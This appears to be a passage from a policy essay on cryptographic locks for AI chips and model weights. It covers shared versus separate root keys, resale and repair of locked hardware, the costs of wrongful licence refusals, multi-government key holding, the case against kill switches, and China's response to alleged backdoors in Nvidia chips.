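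Imitating a locked model, like harvesting memory from locked accelerators, yields some value without opening the lock, but other equipment is needed to use the result. Harvesting uses up the server, whereas imitation leaves the original model running and produces a new one with no lock. The new model may well be weaker, but its holder can copy it without limit.

### Weights that anyone can download

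A developer cannot recall readable weights once it has released them to the public. It can take the file off its website, and it can encrypt later versions or change their terms, but the copies already on other people's computers will still run without a key or any contact with the developer.

Legal terms are not a substitute for a cryptographic key. Clifford and colleagues observe that malicious users may ignore licences that restrict how people may use a model. They give the example of one of Meta's LLaMA models, which was leaked even though users had to accept Meta's terms before downloading it.

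Open models also reduce what a weight lock can deny the holder of a diverted server. In its May 2026 announcement, Nvidia listed DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 among the open models available for Dell's servers. The holder could run any of them immediately. If the locked commercial model is only slightly better at the holder's task, the lock denies only that small advantage.

A chip lock works against open models because it disables the hardware they run on, but it does not make a stolen or downloaded copy unreadable, so the holder can still run it on an unlocked chip. A government that wants to withhold computing power therefore needs to lock chips, whereas keeping one model private requires its developer to lock the weights.

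### One root key for both locks

A chipmaker that offered both chip licences and weight binding might use the same root key for both. The root key is the private key at the top of the certificate chain that a key service checks. A thief who obtained it could forge both licences for diverted chips and the evidence needed to release weights.

Suppose each root key has a 2% chance of leaking during the chips' lifetime, and two separate keys leak independently.

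| Outcome | One shared key | Two separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| The chip lock fails | 2% | 2% |
| The weight lock fails | 2% | 2% |
| At least one lock fails | 2% | About 4% |
| Both locks fail | 2% | 0.04% |

Separate keys make it 50 times less likely that both locks will fail, although they strengthen neither lock and make it more likely that at least one will fail. If only the weight lock fails, the thief still has to find chips to run the model. If only the chip lock fails, the holder of a diverted chip can run open models but not the locked commercial ones.

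Separate keys would also make a leak easier to deal with. If the chips and the weight lock shared a key, revoking it after a leak could stop every honest owner's chips and every protected model at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, which would give the thief longer to use the key. If the weight lock had its own key, developers could suspend key releases without affecting the chips. Speed matters because replacing the key would not bring back weights that a key service had already released to a thief.

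A shared key would also concentrate power, because a government that held it to license exported chips could forge the evidence needed to obtain a developer's weights. Developers would have good reason to refuse such a system, and so would foreign customers who had fine-tuned a model on their own data.

Even with separate root keys, both locks would depend on the same chip and the same manufacturer's firmware, so one flaw there could defeat both. *OpenPcc* combines evidence from several sources so that users do not have to rely on a single provider. This gives weights only limited protection, because they are readable in both the main processor and the GPU, and false evidence about either one could expose them. A developer can reduce the risk by holding the model's key itself and releasing it only when the chipmaker's attestation is valid, the GPU is on a list of named GPUs, and it has passed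 a recent location check.

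## Providing for lawful resale, repair and wrongful shutdown

A key service that accepts only named GPUs, or an authority that licenses only named owners, will reject lawful second owners as well as smugglers unless somebody updates the record. With phones, the previous owner has to do this and often forgets.

### Usable phones that recyclers scrapped

The Wireless Alliance, a recycler in Colorado, buys phones donated to charities and other collectors. *Locked Out*, a 2019 report by the consumer group CoPIRG Foundation, states that the company had scrapped more than 66,000 reusable iPhones since 2015 because they were still locked to earlier owners. A quarter of the iPhones it received in 2018 were locked. The 66,000 figure may be too high, because VICE's *Why Tens of Thousands of Perfectly Good, Donated iPhones Are Shredded* repeats it but also counts 33,000 locked phones among 333,519 reusable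 iPhones.

Few of the donated phones seem to have been stolen. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that the recycler and CoPIRG checked 100 of them at random and found that six had been reported lost and two stolen. The check would miss unreported thefts, but most of the phones would have a lawful history even if the true number of thefts were several times higher.

Locked phones sold for 30% of the price of working ones, roughly the value of their screens. The earlier examples assumed 20%. An owner who forgot to sign out therefore cut the phone's resale value by 70%. AT&T destroyed any trade-in that arrived locked.

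Apple can remove the lock remotely, according to VICE, but the Wireless Alliance said Apple had not answered its requests. CoPIRG proposed that Apple either unlock a phone from a certified recycler if nobody had reported it lost or stolen within 30 days, or ask the last owner to confirm the donation. Resource Recycling (2024) reports that refurbishers were still asking the US Federal Communications Commission for such a system in August 2024.

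For AI chips, only the second proposal would be safe, because a company that diverts its own chips will never report them missing.

Business equipment is a closer comparison, because the recycler usually knows who owns it. Cascade Asset Management reports in its *ITAD Benchmarking Report 2025* (2025) that it handled 25,800 locked devices in three years and unlocked 67% of them with its customers' help, down from 74%. In *Server resale values surge in AI-driven markets*, Daoud (2026) gives the next edition's figure as 68% of 41,100 devices, which left about 13,000 locked. He suggests that manufacturers' controls are becoming stricter, although the rate barely changed between the two editions. Many organisations also have no standard procedure for unlocking equipment they dispose of.

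The owner of an AI server would have far more reason to complete the paperwork, since Cascade's unlocked devices brought in only about $80 each. But failing to unlock a server would also cost more, and that cost is rising. Second-hand servers of all kinds sold in 2025 for about 2.5 times their seven-year average price.

### Transferring a locked chip

*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and later sells them to a Chinese firm. An authority should refuse new licences after that sale, but not after a sale to another Indian company that is allowed to own the GPUs.

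To begin a transfer, the seller could sign a release that names the buyer and lists the identity number of every chip. The authority would confirm that the seller is the recorded owner and that no lender has a claim on the chips. The release would only allow the named buyer to apply for licences. Unlike an owner's release on a phone, it would not remove the lock, so a smuggler could not unlock his own chips by signing one.

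Before paying, the buyer would use attestation to check each chip's identity against the authority's record, which would show whether any were stolen or pledged to a lender. The authority would meanwhile check the buyer as strictly as it checks a new customer.

If both checks passed, the authority would issue licences to the buyer and stop issuing them to the seller. It would record each chip's identity, new owner, site and latest licence number, and keep the earlier owners on file. An agent could hold the buyer's money until the chips accepted their first new licence. Ansari rates a registry tracking chips from factory to destruction as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

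### Where the transfer breaks down

The procedure works only if the seller still exists and cooperates. If the owner goes bankrupt, the employees who could sign a release may have left and taken the credentials with them. The authority would then have to accept a release from whoever the court appoints to manage the company's assets. If a chip's value halves every two years, a three-month wait for the court costs creditors about 8% of that value. The authority would still have to check the buyer, because a shell company might declare bankruptcy to move its chips to a restricted customer.

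When a lender seizes chips after a missed payment, the borrower has good reason to withhold the release. The lender could register its claim when it makes the loan. It could then request a transfer on proof of default, and the borrower could not sell the chips secretly. The licences should continue while the borrower disputes the default, because otherwise the lender could use the lock to pressure the borrower to concede. A foreign bank that is not allowed to own the chips could still arrange their sale to a buyer who is.

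If the manufacturer issues the licences and then goes out of business, every lawful chip stops working when its last licence runs out. If a regulator issues them instead, the chips keep running after the manufacturer is gone, but nobody can sign firmware fixes. The manufacturer could deposit its keys and software with an independent body that would take over, but this would create another copy that thieves could steal. A final, unlimited licence would be simpler, but it would also let any diverted chip that received it run without restriction.

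Repairs cause licensing problems when they change a chip's identity. If the identity is stored inside the GPU package, a technician can replace the circuit board around it and the old licence will still work. Replacing the whole accelerator introduces a chip that isn't registered to that owner. Repairers could keep spares with a starter licence that lasts a few days, so the server can run while the authority updates its record. They would also have to return or destroy the faulty accelerator, because a diverter could otherwise report working chips as broken and ship them abroad.

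A site with no outside network connection can transfer its release, its chips' signed answers and its new licences on a physical drive. It is harder to decide how to treat a chip that has stopped requesting licences. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that has not requested a licence for six months may be in storage, and its owner must be able to start it again.

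### What wrongful refusals cost

Suppose that Castro's 10,000 GPUs stay with an honest owner and need an 18-day licence, or about 20 renewals a year. If the authority wrongly refuses 0.1% of renewals, then

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 chips stop at each renewal

10 × 20 = 200 stoppages a year

If the owner needs two days to correct each refusal, the loss is 400 chip-days out of 3.65 million, or about 0.01%. If one stopped GPU disables its whole eight-GPU server, the loss rises to 0.09%. The interruptions are a bigger nuisance than the lost chip time. With renewal dates spread over the year, a chip would stop about every two days, and a training run using all 10,000 might have to go back to its last saved state each time.

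Errors may also come in batches. If a clerk enters the owner's name wrongly, all 10,000 renewals could fail together. If that happened in one round out of 1,000 and no renewals failed in the others, the average would still be 10 refusals per round. A single owner would expect such a failure once in 50 years, but among 500 owners of this size it would happen ten times a year.

Longer licences reduce the number of errors because the owner renews less often. A grace period gives staff time to correct a wrongful refusal before the chip stops. The authority could provide one by giving the owner a seven-day reserve licence to load only if a renewal fails. The table assumes that staff correct 90% of wrongful refusals within that week.

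| Licence length | Wrongful stoppages a year | The same, with a seven-day reserve | Longest use after renewals stop | The same, with a seven-day reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 520 | 52 | 7 days | 14 days |
| 18 days | 200 | 20 | 18 days | 25 days |
| 91 days | 40 | 4 | 91 days | 98 days |
| 365 days | 10 | 1 | 365 days | 372 days |

Lengthening the licence from 18 days to 91 would prevent 160 stoppages a year but give a diverter up to 73 more days of use. Keeping the 18-day licence and adding the reserve would prevent 180 stoppages a year and give the diverter only seven more days. If detection takes nine months, as assumed earlier, those seven days would extend the diverter's use of the chip from 288 days to 295.

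Owners would still need a way to appeal. Suppose an authority licenses a million chips, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and the authority refuses every diverted chip once during the year. At the same error rate, it would also wrongly refuse honest owners about 19,800 times. About two-thirds of refusals would then be mistakes, so an official who treated a refusal as proof of smuggling would usually be wrong.

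The difficult choice is whether chips should keep running during an appeal. If they do, and appeals take 30 days, shell companies will appeal just to gain that time. The authority could let chips keep running only if they pass a new location check or an inspector has seen them at the recorded site. Most honest owners could meet that condition, but a diverter whose chips were already in another country could not.

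### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever controls the licence key can keep diverted chips running or stop lawful ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes that licences need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. Ansari writes that such arrangements could reduce any single party's control of the off-switch. A majority rule would do so, but requiring unanimity would increase that control, because any one government could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

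The table compares three rules for five key holders. It assumes that each holder, independently of the others, has a 2% chance of losing its key to thieves during the chips' lifetime and is unavailable on 1% of days.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Holders who must refuse to stop a chip | Chance that absences halt renewals on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 9.6% | Five | Practically zero |
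| Three of five | 0.008% | Three | 0.001% |
| All five | Practically zero | One | 4.9% |

Requiring three of five is the best of these rules, as long as the holders are independent. But three close allies of the United States might act together. Ansari notes that nobody has prototyped a similar scheme, in which several parties must approve a training run, and that it is still unclear who would choose the signatories.

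The power to release a lock carries a similar risk. A reader of Monahan's *Activation Locks Are Trashing Millions of Usable Phones, Refurbishers Tell the FCC* objected to the refurbishers' request, arguing that a master key for phones would attract criminals and tempt the people in charge of it. Splitting the key among several holders answers most of that objection but slows each release.

### The case against kill switches

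Nvidia's 2025 statement and Castro's 2024 article set out the main arguments against giving anyone the power to disable chips remotely. Nvidia argues that a kill switch is a deliberate vulnerability, a single point through which attackers could stop otherwise well-defended systems. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in common processors, governments and companies worked quickly to remove the risk, and Nvidia sees no sense in adding a new flaw on purpose. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws in its design, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

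Nvidia's argument is strong against a remote shutdown command, because a thief with the command key could stop every connected chip at once. It is weaker against an expiring licence. A stolen licence key would let a thief keep chips running, but the thief could stop lawful chips only by blocking renewals until their existing licences ran out. With 18-day licences and a reserve, even the owners next due for renewal would have a week before their chips stopped.

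Nvidia also argues that there is no good *secret* backdoor, but the published proposals describe locks that buyers would know about. Disclosure lets independent researchers look for flaws before anyone relies on the lock, though it does not make a bad design safe, as the Clipper chip showed.

Nvidia raises the issue of trust, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Castro adds that the lock would raise costs without benefiting customers, and that both American and foreign users would fear a shutdown by the US government.

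Narrow grounds for refusal would help. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, periodically reviewing which technologies they cover, and adding substantive and procedural safeguards. For a lock against diversion, the sales contract could allow refusal only after a sale to a barred owner or a failed location check that the owner cannot explain. The buyer would still have to trust the authority not to widen those grounds later. It is reasonable to worry about this, because Nvidia's location software was still optional when the Turkish broadcaster TRT World described it in December 2025, and less than a year later Nvidia decided to require it of some customers.

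Nvidia's point that users control the locks on their phones applies to a phone's first owner, but the recycler in Colorado cannot use a lawfully acquired phone unless the previous owner or Apple releases it. Like the recycler, the holder of a licensed chip depends on someone else's consent to use it.

A phone lock protects the owner from thieves, so most owners want it, whereas a chip licence enforces an export policy, partly against the owner. Nvidia's distinction therefore matters for consent, even though it fails for resale. The locks on phones sold on credit are a better comparison, since the seller controls them and the customer presumably accepts the lock to get the credit. A chip buyer might likewise accept a licence in return for faster export approval.

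Nvidia's principle would also permit a lock whose release key is held by the chip's owner. Such a lock could make hijacked servers useless to cargo thieves without giving any government new power. It would not stop smugglers, because they own the chips they divert and would hold the key.

Castro's argument about foreign pressure is harder to answer. US officials worry that China could disable internet-connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports, so they can hardly expect other countries to welcome an American off-switch in their data centres. The possibility of misuse is enough to cause concern, and Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. Requiring a majority of several governments to approve a shutdown could prevent Washington from acting alone, but Washington would first have to agree to share the power.

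CSIS draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or decided against buying it, partly because its software gives the United States control over it. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also influenced them, so the example does not show how many buyers a lock alone would drive away. Buyers of American chips already rely on the United States for repairs, updates and replacements. A lock would give the United States a much faster way to exploit that dependence.

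### China's response and the search for other suppliers

Both Castro and CSIS expect locks to send customers to rival chipmakers. CSIS names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies could benefit. The best-documented reaction to a suspected lock so far is China's.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, citing three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and demanded documents about the alleged backdoor risks, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account reportedly linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that hardware backdoors could shut the chip down remotely. It advised Chinese consumers to avoid Nvidia's products, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

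Chinese companies seem to have been less worried than their government. dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s to meet Chinese demand in the week of the summons. After the United States approved sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese companies ordered about 2 million for 2026, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). In January 2026 Beijing restricted H200 imports to special cases such as university research. Experts suggested motives including support for Chinese chipmakers, security concerns and bargaining over trade.

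By May Beijing was blocking the H20, the H200 and a gaming card that AI developers had been buying. According to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which cites the Financial Times, Beijing did this to help Huawei and Cambricon catch up with their American rivals. Huawei expected its AI chip sales to rise by at least 60% in 2026. Chinese customers were therefore changing suppliers, but the reported cause was industrial policy.

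Some of the buyers with the most to fear from an American off-switch still sought Nvidia hardware. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations with military ties. Some of the tenders explicitly asked for Nvidia chips, although the records do not show what the suppliers delivered. In November 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cited an estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips provided 22% of China's AI computing power. The newspaper suggested that the new American limits on overseas data centres could strengthen Huawei, but that would result from restricted supply rather than fear of an off-switch.

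None of these accounts describes a customer who left Nvidia because of a lock. But they are a poor test of the prediction, because China has its own chipmakers to promote and, if Nvidia is telling the truth, the H20 had no lock. They do show that a government can use even an unproven claim of a kill switch to discourage people from buying a foreign chip, which supports part of the critics' case.

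Buyers in countries with no AI chipmaker of their own would provide better evidence. A manufacturer could offer them the same server with and without an expiring licence and see what discount they demanded for accepting the licence. At the American price of about $550,000, a 5% discount would cost the manufacturer $27,500 per server, which governments could compare with the value of the diversion the licence prevented.
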